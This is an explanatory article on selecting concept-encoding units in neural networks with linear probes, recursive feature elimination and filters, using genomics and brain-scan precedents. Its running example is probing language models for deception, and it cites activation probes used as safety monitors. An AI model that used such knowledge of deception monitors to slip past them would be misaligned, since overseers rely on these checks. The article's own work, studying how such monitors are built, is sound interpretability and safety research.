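# Finding concept-encoding units in neural networks with linear probes and feature selection

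## Hidden units, labelled activations and linear probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. To find out whether a network internally registers a concept, such as that a statement is a lie, researchers often treat those numbers as candidate variables. They collect texts that do and do not show the concept, record the numbers each text produces, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the concept from them. They then use feature selection, a set of methods for discarding variables, to reduce the candidates to a few. One common method, recursive feature elimination (RFE), repeatedly drops the variables with the smallest weights and refits the classifier. The result is a short list of places in the network that are related to the concept. Most of the difficulty is in working out what this list is evidence of.

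### Units and activations

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for every token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the stream instead of replacing it, a running sum that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

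r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the stream into a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of that vector on its own, and a second matrix brings the result back to the stream's width. The entries just after the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons.

A hidden unit, or simply a unit, is one coordinate of this internal activity, usually an MLP neuron or one dimension of the residual stream. Its activation is its value at a given token of a given text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for the MLP case because the axes of the residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's outputs, provided every matrix that connects to the stream is adjusted to match. Each coordinate would then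 hold a different mixture of the old ones, so nothing except what the paper calls quirks of the optimiser ties a concept to one dimension of the stream. MLP neurons can't be rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function is applied to each of them separately. The literature calls such coordinates a privileged basis, and a search for meaningful single units is more likely to succeed there.

### From labelled texts to a table

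A 50-token text passing through 32 layers with a residual stream 4,096 wide produces about 6.5 million residual activations, far more than anyone can use, so the researcher has to choose which layer and which token to read. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reads the stream at every layer, at the last token of the model's response, on the reasoning that the model has by then fully committed to an honest or a deceptive answer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reads the last token, generally a punctuation mark, and uses either a single layer or all layers joined end to end. To detect the language of a document, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron over all the tokens. Averaging is convenient but cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. For facts about people, they read only the surname, so that a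 first name would not reveal the person's gender.

The activations form a table with n rows, one per example text, and p columns, one per unit. The entry x<sub>ij</sub> is the activation of unit j on example i. A separate column holds the labels, with y<sub>i</sub> = +1 if the concept is present in example i and −1 if it is absent. All the selection methods use these activations and labels.

The labels need as much care as the activations. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for units that respond to politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few of which concern people, a unit that responds to any person will look like a politician unit. If every example is a person's name, a unit that responds to political content in general will also look like one. In each case the two concepts coincide across the table's rows, so the table can't be used to tell which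 one a unit's column follows.

These tables have many more columns than rows. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested its probes on 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight writing styles. A single residual layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096 dimensions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses all 32 layers, which gives 131,072 columns, or about 328 for each example in a dataset of 400. Counts of MLP neurons can be higher still. In the Pythia family, which Gurnee and colleagues studied, they range from 12,288 in the smallest model to 524,288 in the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Larger datasets exist, but even *Before the Choice* (2026) had only 2,625 training examples for 5,376 dimensions. It included a control probe to check that the method was sensitive enough, and that probe's score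 rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.752 with 852. A weak result on a few hundred examples may therefore reflect the size of the dataset rather than the content of the network.

### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations while the network itself stays fixed. It gives every unit a weight w<sub>j</sub>, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds the products and a constant b into a score z = w·x + b. A positive score counts as "concept present". The logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the score into a probability. Training means finding the w and b that minimise

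(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log(1 + exp(−y<sub>i</sub>(w·x<sub>i</sub> + b))) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>²

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method for fitting such probes, uses this form. The first term is the logistic loss, which is large for confident mistakes. An example with score 2 has a loss of about 0.13 if its label is +1 and about 2.13 if its label is −1. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers usually pick λ by trying several values on data held back from training.

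With so many columns, the penalty is practically necessary. Gao and colleagues point out that labelled activations are often nearly separable, meaning that some linear score puts almost all positives on one side and all negatives on the other. When the separation is complete, doubling every weight of a separating probe always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Adding the penalty makes the solution finite. It also spreads weight across units that carry the same signal, because two weights of 0.5 incur a smaller penalty than one weight of 1. But it almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so the fitted probe uses all p units. This is called a dense probe, and selecting a handful of units from it takes a further step.

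The scale of a unit's activations matters when its weight is read as a measure of importance. A unit whose activations vary by 0.01 needs a weight a hundred times larger than a unit whose activations vary by 1 to move the score equally. Gao and colleagues therefore first standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, computing both on the training rows only to avoid leakage from the test data.

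Probes are often judged by accuracy and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose three deceptive answers score 5, 4 and 3, and three honest ones score 2, 1 and −1. Every deceptive answer scores above every honest one, so AUROC is 1. But with the threshold at zero, the probe misclassifies two honest answers, and its accuracy is only 0.67. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one class is much more common. If nine answers in ten are honest, a classifier that labels every answer honest has an accuracy of 0.9 but an AUROC of 0.5. On good probes the two measures are close. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*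 reports an AUROC of 0.999 and an accuracy of 0.983 for its smallest model. Gurnee and colleagues prefer a third measure, F1, because they care mostly about the positive class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe flags).

### Where probes came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recounts that researchers were training classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties by 2015. The term "linear probe" comes from work in computer vision by Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error over a thousand categories fell almost without interruption from 0.99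 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random, so a good probe score does not prove that the network has learned anything about the property being probed.

Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features may overfit, fitting accidents of the training examples, which would make its readings "entirely meaningless". Some layers of their image models had millions of features. For Inception v3, another image classifier, their crude remedy was to keep 1,000 randomly chosen features for each probe, from layers that had between about 4,000 and 426,320. Error still fell smoothly with depth. A thousand random units were evidently enough to carry much of the signal, which is a reason to be cautious about any particular thousand that a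 more sophisticated method picks.

Those probes measured whole layers. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), by Fahim Dalvi and colleagues, extended the method to single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this work as automating the search for neurons that learn a concept. Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on neurons from language models, ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights, and then masked all but the top or bottom few per cent. The classifier did distinctly better with the top neurons than with the bottom ones.

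### Why look for a few units

The simplest reason to use only a few neurons is that a person can inspect them. Someone can look up the texts on which one neuron is most active, or plot its activations on French and non-French text, and repeat this for ten neurons, but not for all 4,096 neurons in a weighted sum.

A second motive for finding such units is to intervene on them. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) suppressed a selected group of neurons and found lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and on other benchmarks. *H-Neurons* (2025) fits one sparse linear classifier across all of a model's neurons to find those associated with hallucination. It also gives a practical reason to keep the group small. If the sparsity penalty is too weak, the classifier also selects neurons that the model needs for language in general, and changing those neurons damages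 the model.

Saving compute on monitoring is the weakest reason to look for a small set of units, because even a dense probe on one layer needs very little. Probes began as diagnostic tools, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors that work from activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) estimates that they use several orders of magnitude less compute than a language model acting as the monitor. A dense probe on one layer takes a few thousand multiplications per reading, while the model's own pass over a token takes billions, so cutting those thousands to twenty saves almost nothing. A small set helps more when the candidates span every layer, since the monitor then has far fewer activations to collect and store.

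### Why a concept may not sit in single units

Some concepts seem to have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only in French text or in Go code. Other concepts clearly do not, which makes them harder to find. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, shows this with small networks that have to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature is rarely present, the networks store more than two of them, as overlapping directions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if two features seldom occur together.

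Units in a real model can respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues describe three neurons in one layer that are all active on the phrase "social security". Each is also active on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers examined. A linear probe on the three neurons can therefore detect the phrase, even though a search for a single neuron dedicated to it would fail. The researchers stress that mixed units do not by themselves prove superposition, because features rotated relative to the neuron axes would also produce them, even with fewer features than dimensions.

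A concept may also need several units because it is a compound. A network could represent "living female footballer" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe would then do badly with one of those neurons and well with all three, as it would under superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons for falsehood, the concept in their study nearest to deception. Probes on true and false factual statements kept improving until they had about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer, and the researchers suspected that even these probes detected unexpected completions more than falsehood.

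More recent evidence is more favourable to using individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model matches a verb to its subject. Neurons worked as well for this as the features of sparse autoencoders, learned directions that many researchers had adopted because they thought single neurons mixed too many concepts. However, grammatical agreement is much more clearly defined than deception, and they chose their neurons by estimating each one's effect on the output rather than by probing.

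### Three claims about a selected set

A claim to have found a model's deception units may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim about a set of units is that it predicts the concept. This means that a probe restricted to those units scores well on examples that were not used to choose or train it. Such a result shows that the units carry information about the concept, which can be true of many sets at once.

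The claim that these units, rather than others, carry the concept is stronger. To support it, the chosen set has to beat other sets of the same size, and it should stay much the same when the researcher draws new examples. Gurnee and colleagues give a reason for doubt. When they searched for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, one to five neurons usually stood out, but all of the top fifty still scored high. They also warn that a method that seeks the smallest adequate set may miss important neurons because another neuron duplicates them in the data.

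The strongest claim is that the network uses the units, so that changing their activations would change its behaviour in the expected way. A successful probe does not establish this. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained separately from the network and its success is a correlation. He cites experiments in which a network was trained on data where a linguistic property never varied, and so could not help with the task, yet a probe could still learn to read the property from the network's activations. Choosing the units more carefully does not solve the problem, because the table of activations and labels does not record what the rest of the network does with those activations.

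## Recursive feature elimination, step by step

A dense probe on 10,000 units gives every unit a weight, but a researcher may want only ten units. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten units from 10,000, which is too many to try. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) avoids that search by being greedy, meaning that it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revisits it. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) introduced RFE in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* to find small sets of genes that distinguish one kind of tissue from another. Their data had genes as columns and patients as rows, but the procedure is the same with units as columns and texts as rows.

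### The procedure

1. Standardise every unit, using the training examples only.
2. Train a linear classifier on all the units that remain.
3. Score each unit j by its squared weight, w<sub>j</sub>².
4. Drop the unit with the lowest score, or a fixed percentage of the lowest-scoring units.
5. Return to step 2 and continue until no units are left, recording the order in which they went.
6. Choose how many units to keep by cross-validation, and read the set of that size off the record.

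The classifier in step 2 can be the logistic probe described earlier. Guyon and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between the two classes where the margin on either side is widest. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine the SVM's weights.

RFE never restores a unit it has removed, so its sets are nested, and its best five units are always among its best six. It therefore can't always find the best set of each size, because the best single unit may not belong to the best pair. The units that last longest are also not necessarily the most informative individually, because their weights reflect what they add to the other remaining units.

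For ten-fold cross-validation in step 6, the researcher divides the training examples into ten parts, runs steps 1 to 5 on nine of them, tests the set of each size on the tenth, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. The elimination has to start afresh in every fold. Otherwise, the held-out examples would have helped to choose the units, and the score would be too high. Each fold may end with different units, so cross-validation determines only the size of the set. The researcher then runs the elimination on all the training examples to choose the units.

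Sometimes cross-validation can't determine even how many features to keep. Guyon and colleagues used the leave-one-out version, which holds out one example at a time. On their leukaemia data it gave no errors at seven of the eight sizes they tried between 1,024 genes and 8, so they called it "of little use" for choosing a size. When they then searched the genes RFE had kept for the best combination, they easily found a pair with no leave-one-out errors and a wide margin, but a classifier using that pair misclassified 13 of 34 new patients. RFE's greedy search had overfitted less than this more thorough one, and they said they did not understand why.

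### Why the score is the squared weight

A sensible measure of a unit's importance is how much worse the classifier's objective becomes without it. Measuring this directly would mean refitting the classifier once for each candidate, which would take 10,000 fits just to choose the first unit to remove. The squared weight estimates it from the existing fit.

Let L(w) be the objective that training minimises, such as the logistic loss plus the penalty on large weights. If the weights change by small amounts δ<sub>j</sub>, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in L as

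ΔL ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> g<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>j</sub> + ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> h<sub>jk</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>k</sub>

where g<sub>j</sub> is the slope of L with respect to weight j and h<sub>jk</sub> its second derivative with respect to weights j and k. Training has found the minimum, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. Removing unit j means setting its weight to zero, which is a change of δ<sub>j</sub> = −w<sub>j</sub>, with the other weights left alone. Only one term of the double sum survives:

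ΔL ≈ ½ h<sub>jj</sub> w<sub>j</sub>²

If the curvature h<sub>jj</sub> is the same for all units, ranking them by ΔL is the same as ranking them by w<sub>j</sub>². Guyon and colleagues took this argument from Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method by LeCun and colleagues for pruning neural network connections. For a linear SVM, which minimizes half the sum of the squared weights under constraints, Guyon and colleagues found that ΔL is exactly ½w<sub>j</sub>², assuming the support vectors and their influence stay fixed.

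For the logistic probe the curvature is

h<sub>jj</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub>(1 − q<sub>i</sub>) x<sub>ij</sub>² + λ

where q<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the probe assigns to the concept in example i. Standardising makes the average of x<sub>ij</sub>² equal to 1 for every unit. The curvatures are then similar, though not identical, because examples near the boundary count for more.

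The approximation has a weakness that matters later. It removes one unit and holds the rest still. If two units j and k go together, the expansion has a third term:

ΔL ≈ ½ h<sub>jj</sub>w<sub>j</sub>² + ½ h<sub>kk</sub>w<sub>k</sub>² + h<sub>jk</sub>w<sub>j</sub>w<sub>k</sub>

When two units are unrelated, h<sub>jk</sub> is close to zero, so removing both increases the loss by about the sum of their individual scores. When they are nearly identical and have equal weights, h<sub>jk</sub> is about as large as h<sub>jj</sub>, so removing both increases the loss by about twice that sum. Recursive feature elimination therefore retrains the probe after each removal instead of ranking the units once and removing the lowest-ranked ones.

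### What happens without standardising

An unstandardised unit can rank too high or too low. Suppose two units carry the same signal, but the activations of one are ten times as large. Changing the output through the larger unit takes a smaller weight, which incurs a smaller penalty, so a penalised classifier gives that unit ten times the weight. Once the weights are squared, its score is a hundred times higher, even though the two units are equally informative. This fits the criticism in *Recursive Feature Selection with Significant Variables of Support Vectors* that RFE with an SVM is prone to select noisy genes with high expression values.

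When signals are unrelated and the penalty is light, the distortion is reversed, and squaring the weights exaggerates the importance of units with small activations. In either case, the ranking partly depends on the scale on which activations are measured.

Standardising can cause problems, especially with MLP neurons that are silent on most texts. If a neuron is active on only one of 400 texts, its standardised activation on that text is about 20, while a typical value for other units is around 1. The classifier can easily use such a neuron to fit a single text that is hard to classify. Guyon and colleagues also found extreme values in their colon cancer data, and reduced them by passing the standardised values through a squashing function.

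### A worked example with copied units

For example, a probe might read four standardised units, three of them near-identical copies that share a strong signal for the concept and the fourth carrying a weaker, independent signal. The L2 penalty spreads the weight for the strong signal evenly across the copies, so each copy gets a weight of 0.3, while the weaker unit gets 0.4. If the penalty is light, the copies' combined weight stays at about 0.9 however many of them remain.

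| Fit | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | Weaker unit | RFE drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | copy C |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 | weaker unit |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | – | – | copy B |
| 4 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |

A one-shot ranking uses only the first row. It ranks the weaker unit first, with a squared weight of 0.16 against 0.09 for each copy, so a researcher keeping a single unit would keep the wrong one. RFE first drops one of the copies. After retraining, the weights of the two remaining copies rise to 0.45 each, above that of the weaker unit, so RFE drops the weaker unit next. The last unit left is a copy, which now has the full weight of 0.9.

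RFE does worse than the one-shot ranking if the researcher wants two units. RFE keeps two copies of one signal and drops the other signal, while the one-shot ranking keeps the weaker unit and one copy. RFE needs three units to cover both signals here.

In an example that favours their method, Guyon and colleagues take two copies of one feature, with weights of 1/4 each, and three copies of another equally useful feature, with weights of 1/6 each. The one-shot ranking picks both copies of the first feature. RFE removes a copy of the second, the remaining two rise to 1/4, and after two more removals one copy of each feature is left. They conclude that RFE removes redundancy automatically. Together, the two examples support a weaker conclusion, that RFE corrects for the way copies dilute one another's weights but may still keep a duplicate of a strong signal over a weaker signal that adds something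 new.

In both examples, which copy survives has nothing to do with the concept. Real copies are never quite identical, so the first fit might give them weights of 0.302, 0.300 and 0.298, and the procedure would remove the third. Another sample of texts could easily change the order. Guyon and colleagues report that a slight change in the set of features often produced a completely different ordering. Stability scores measure this problem by comparing the sets selected from resampled data. A reader who sees only the final list cannot tell that two other units carried the same signal as copy A, and could mistake A for the only one.

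### Step size and cost

Ranking all 10,000 units takes 10,000 fits if one unit is removed at a time, and far fewer if a percentage is removed at each step. Later fits also take less computation because they include fewer units, so the table also gives the total computation in multiples of one fit on all 10,000 units, assuming that the computation for a fit is proportional to the number of units in it.

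| Units dropped per round | Number of fits | Total work, in full-size fits |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | about 5,000 |
| 10% | about 80 | about 10 |
| Half | 14 | about 2 |
| Half down to about 313, then one | about 318 | about 7 |

Ten-fold cross-validation, with a final run on all the training data, multiplies each number of fits by about eleven. One-at-a-time elimination then needs 110,000 fits, and more if the researcher tunes the penalty inside each fold.

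On a Pentium processor, Guyon and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to rank 2,000 genes from 62 samples, and three hours for the leukaemia data, which had 7,129 genes from 72 samples. Xu and Setiono (2015), in *Gene selection for cancer classification using a hybrid of univariate and multivariate feature selection methods*, say that RFE's running time is at least on the order of m²n², for m features and n examples. By that formula, the earlier table covering all 32 layers of a language model, with 131,072 columns and 400 examples, would take roughly 10,000 times as long as the leukaemia data. To save time, Xu and Setiono discard most features with a quick test of each one individually and run RFE only on the rest, but this loses any feature that is useful only in combination with others.

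Step size also affects which units survive. In the worked example, dropping half of the four units removes two copies and leaves one copy with the weaker unit, so the coarse step happens to find the better pair. But a coarse step can also remove the strongest signal in the data. If ten copies of a strong signal have weights of 0.09 each and ten independent weaker units have weights of 0.4 each, halving removes all ten copies in the first round, before any of them can take over the others' share of the weight. Removing one unit at a time would have kept at least one copy until after the weaker units had gone.

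Guyon and colleagues got better results removing genes one at a time than in chunks, but the difference was significant only for sets of fewer than 100 genes. They therefore suggested removing chunks at first and single genes once a few hundred were left. A 2025 study of gene activity, *Molecular mechanisms of lipid metabolism abnormalities driving sepsis and atrial fibrillation*, still uses this compromise, halving the set of genes while more than 50 remain and then removing them one at a time, inside a nested ten-fold cross-validation. Its schedule would need fewer than 50 fits per run on 10,000 units.

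### What genomics learned

RFE became well known for its results on data from patients with acute lymphoblastic or acute myeloid leukaemia. The data covered the activity of 7,129 genes in each patient, with 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. Golub and colleagues had already separated the two types with a filter, a method that scores each gene on its own. Their score was the difference between a gene's average activity in the two types, divided by the sum of its standard deviations in each. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* (Zervakis, Blazadonakis and colleagues, 2009) cites the usual comparison of 50 genes for the filter with 8 for RFE.

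To compare the methods, Guyon and colleagues trained the same kind of SVM on the genes each method selected and counted each SVM's errors on the 34 test patients.

| Genes kept | Errors with RFE's genes | Errors with the filter's genes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,129 (all) | 5 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2 |
| 64 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

RFE does better with small sets, but by less than "8 instead of 50" implies. Using the filter's best eight genes, the classifier misclassified only three patients. In the researchers' own test, RFE's advantage in error rate reached 84.1% confidence, below their 95% standard. Confidence was 99.2% on a stricter measure, the number of doubtful cases the classifier would have to leave unclassified to make no errors. The sizes of 8 and 16 are also the ones that did best on the test patients, rather than sizes fixed beforehand.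 When Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated RFE's selection inside each fold, the near-zero error on the leukaemia data rose to about 5%.

Their rerun also changes the reason for selecting genes, because selection hardly improved the predictions. On both the leukaemia data and a set of colon samples, the corrected error stayed almost level as RFE removed genes, until about 64 were left, and then rose sharply. The benefit of selection was that a classifier could do without most of the genes. That is useful for a diagnostic test, but we learn little from it about the discarded genes.

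Those genes were often informative. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive SVM feature selection and sample classification for mass-spectrometry and microarray data*, used real breast cancer measurements to build test data in which they knew which genes were informative. They took 300 genes that differed between two types of tumour and added 700 that they had made uninformative by shuffling the sample labels. Their own recursive SVM method, a close relative of RFE, predicted the tumour type more accurately than a filter did but recovered fewer of the 300 informative genes. RFE recovered fewer still. The researchers attribute this to correlation between genes, because a method that selects complementary genes tends to leave out those that duplicate information it already has. They acknowledge that their design favours filters, because they had defined an informative gene by its individual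 difference between the classes. Even so, the experiment shows that a set of genes can classify well while omitting informative ones. RFE looks for a small set that classifies well, so a researcher who wants every unit related to a concept should not expect it to find them all.

Feature selection can pick features that track the wrong concept, as happened with the colon data. The samples came from tumours and normal tissue, but the normal ones contained more muscle cells, so a classifier could separate many of them by muscle content alone. With 31 training samples, both the filter and RFE ranked a smooth-muscle gene first. When Guyon and colleagues used all 62 samples, the highest-ranked smooth-muscle gene fell to 41st under RFE with an SVM, but was fifth under the filter and fourth and first under RFE with two other linear classifiers. As with the politician neurons described earlier, two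 concepts coincided in the labelled examples.

Guyon and colleagues credit the SVM's reliance on borderline cases for the low ranking of the muscle genes. A few samples had unusual muscle content for their class, and because they lay near the boundary, they had a large influence on the weights. This reliance also makes the method sensitive to errors in the data. Niijima and Kuhara (2006), in *Recursive gene selection based on maximum margin criterion*, object that noise and outliers easily affect an SVM's weights when samples are few, and a mislabelled example is likely to be a borderline case. Ambroise and McLachlan note doubts about the labels of six of the 62 colon samples.

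No classifier has proved consistently best inside RFE. Zervakis and colleagues compared several on separate test sets. With ridge regression, which penalises squared weights as the logistic probe does, RFE reached an accuracy of 0.89 on breast cancer data but only 0.67 on colon data. With an SVM, it reached 0.79 on the breast cancer data and 0.89 on the colon data. The reversal is large, but the exact figures mean little because each test set had fewer than 20 samples and the researchers used test performance to choose how many features to keep.

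Geneticists could check a selected gene against what biologists already knew. Guyon and colleagues did this for their top seven colon genes and found a plausible link to cancer for every one. One of the seven was a gene from *Trypanosoma brucei*, a parasite. They first suspected an error, then found work reporting that people infected with trypanosomes develop resistance to colon cancer, and suggested that a vaccine might be possible. The thesis they cite concerned a different species, *Trypanosoma cruzi*, in rats. They say they had not verified any of these links by experiment. If researchers can find a justification for even a parasite gene in human tissue, then a plausible explanation for each selected item is weak evidence that the selection was right. Interpreting a selected neuron by finding a theme in the texts that most activate it carries a similar risk.

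### Brain scans

Neuroscientists adopted RFE for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Here the columns are voxels and the labels are what a person saw or heard. This use is closer to research on neural networks, because researchers want to know where and how a brain represents a category, as well as whether they can predict it.

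In *Decoding Multiple Sound Categories in the Human Temporal Cortex*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2015) played six people 42 sounds from seven categories, including speech, animals and music. They trained a classifier on five of each person's seven scanning runs and tested it on the other two. RFE dropped half the voxels per round, and the researchers chose the final number by cross-validation within the training runs. The classifier identified the categories well above chance, though less accurately when tested on a person whose data was not used in training. The selected voxels were scattered over two neighbouring folds of the temporal lobe rather than grouped into one compact region for each category, which the researchers interpreted as evidence of a distributed representation.

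RFE tends to drop some of the neighbouring voxels that carry the same information, so even a compact region could appear as scattered points. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers mapped only voxels that survived in more than one repetition and in more than one person, but this can't restore voxels that RFE dropped as duplicates.

In *Feedback from human posterior parietal cortex enables visuospatial category representations*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2017) ran RFE on brain activity recorded while twelve people sorted dots by their position on a screen. The regions they analysed ranged from 598 to 10,213 voxels. They removed 20% of the voxels per round and stopped when accuracy had not improved for ten rounds. They also tried keeping a set number of the most active voxels and report similar results, so their conclusion about which regions held the information evidently did not depend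 on which voxels RFE chose. To test whether one region influenced another, they used a separate analysis of whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in the other. They used the selected voxels only to decide where to centre that analysis.

### From genes and voxels to hidden units

The neuron studies introduced earlier mostly use methods related to RFE. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of a single classifier, as in the one-shot ranking of the worked example. *H-Neurons* selects neurons with a sparsity penalty. The closest method to RFE is Gurnee and colleagues' adaptive thresholding, which also retrains a probe on a shrinking set of neurons. There seems to be no clear published case of RFE itself being applied to a language model's activations to find units that encode deception.

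The experience from genomics should carry over fairly directly, because both tables have many more columns than rows. The leukaemia study had 188 genes per training patient, and the 32-layer table has about 328 columns per text. The 32-layer table probably also contains duplicated signals, because the residual stream is a running sum and the same coordinate can hold nearly the same value at neighbouring layers. When RFE is run across all layers, there may therefore be many more than three copies of a signal, and the layer it selects may be as accidental as the unit.

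## Other ways to choose units

Researchers who study neural networks have mostly used methods other than RFE to choose units. The methods that take the least compute don't need a classifier. The one that takes the most compute searches for the best set of a given size and can sometimes prove that the set it found is the best. In the one large comparison, the methods scored similarly on new examples, but they can still choose quite different units, mainly because they treat duplicates differently.

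### Scoring one unit at a time

A filter, like the one Golub and colleagues used on genes, scores each unit on its own and keeps the k highest. The simplest score is the difference between a unit's average activation on positive and on negative examples:

s<sub>j</sub> = (1/|P|) Σ<sub>i∈P</sub> x<sub>ij</sub> − (1/|N|) Σ<sub>i∈N</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>

where P is the set of positive examples and N the set of negative ones. Researchers usually rank units by the size of this difference and ignore its sign, because a unit that goes quiet when the concept appears is as informative as one that becomes active.

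A unit with large activations can have a large difference in means even if its two classes overlap heavily. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the variation between the classes with the variation inside them. For two classes it is

F<sub>j</sub> = (|P||N|/n) · s<sub>j</sub>² / v<sub>j</sub>

where v<sub>j</sub> is the variance within the classes. Suppose there are 200 examples of each class, so that the first factor is 100. A unit with a mean difference of 1.0 and a within-class variance of 4 has an F of 25. A unit with a difference of only 0.5 but a variance of 0.25 has an F of 100, and it separates the classes better. On standardised units the two filters always give the same ranking, because every unit then has the same total variance, and a wider gap between the means leaves less of it inside the classes.

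Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>y</sub> ∫ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] dx

where x is the activation and y the label. It is 0 if the two are independent, and 1 bit if the activation settles a label that is equally often positive and negative. It can also pick up patterns that the other two scores miss. A unit might stay near zero on deceptive answers and swing far in either direction on honest ones, so that both classes have the same mean. But a linear probe can't use that pattern, because it gives the unit a single weight and its score only rises in one direction. If a linear probe comes next, mutual information may waste places on such units.

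Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that respond to single medical diagnoses. They measured a neuron's "surprisal" for a diagnosis as −log of the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information, and its "selectivity" as that surprisal divided by the neuron's total over all diagnoses. Their search scored higher on both measures than sparse probes did. This is weak evidence against the probes, because the search examined every pair of neuron and diagnosis on those same measures and so could not have scored lower. Surprisal also depends only on a neuron's rank, so the top neuron of 2,304 scores 7.74 for any diagnosis, even one the network does not represent. One of the four neurons they report has that maximum score and a p-value of 1.00.

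All filters can miss units that are useful only in combination. Suppose unit A's activation is y + 2e, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and e is something irrelevant, such as text length. Unit B's activation is e. Subtracting 2B from A gives the label exactly, so a probe with both units makes no errors. But B alone is unrelated to the concept, so every filter ranks it at the bottom. Filters also don't remove duplicates. In the earlier example with three copies of a strong signal and one weaker unit, a filter that keeps three units keeps the three copies.

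Even so, filters are still standard in 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks units by mean difference on the training examples and fits a probe to the top k for each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, code and toxicity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mutual information to choose 1, 20 or 100 learned features, and repeats the selection in every cross-validation fold.

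*Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies the mean difference to learned directions but corrects for scale differently. It divides each activation by the direction's average activation over the examples where it is active. This keeps scores low for units that are active on very few texts. For example, a unit that is active on one of 200 positive examples and on no negative ones scores 0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would raise its score twentyfold, to 0.1.

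### Penalties that set weights to zero

An L1-penalised probe selects units while it fits. It has the same logistic loss as the dense probe, but the penalty is on absolute rather than squared weights:

logistic loss + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |w<sub>j</sub>|

The slope of the squared penalty approaches zero as a weight shrinks, so shrinking a small weight further barely reduces the penalty, and the weight never reaches exactly zero. The L1 penalty has the same slope, λ, however small the weight is, so a unit's weight stays at exactly zero unless changing it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than λ.

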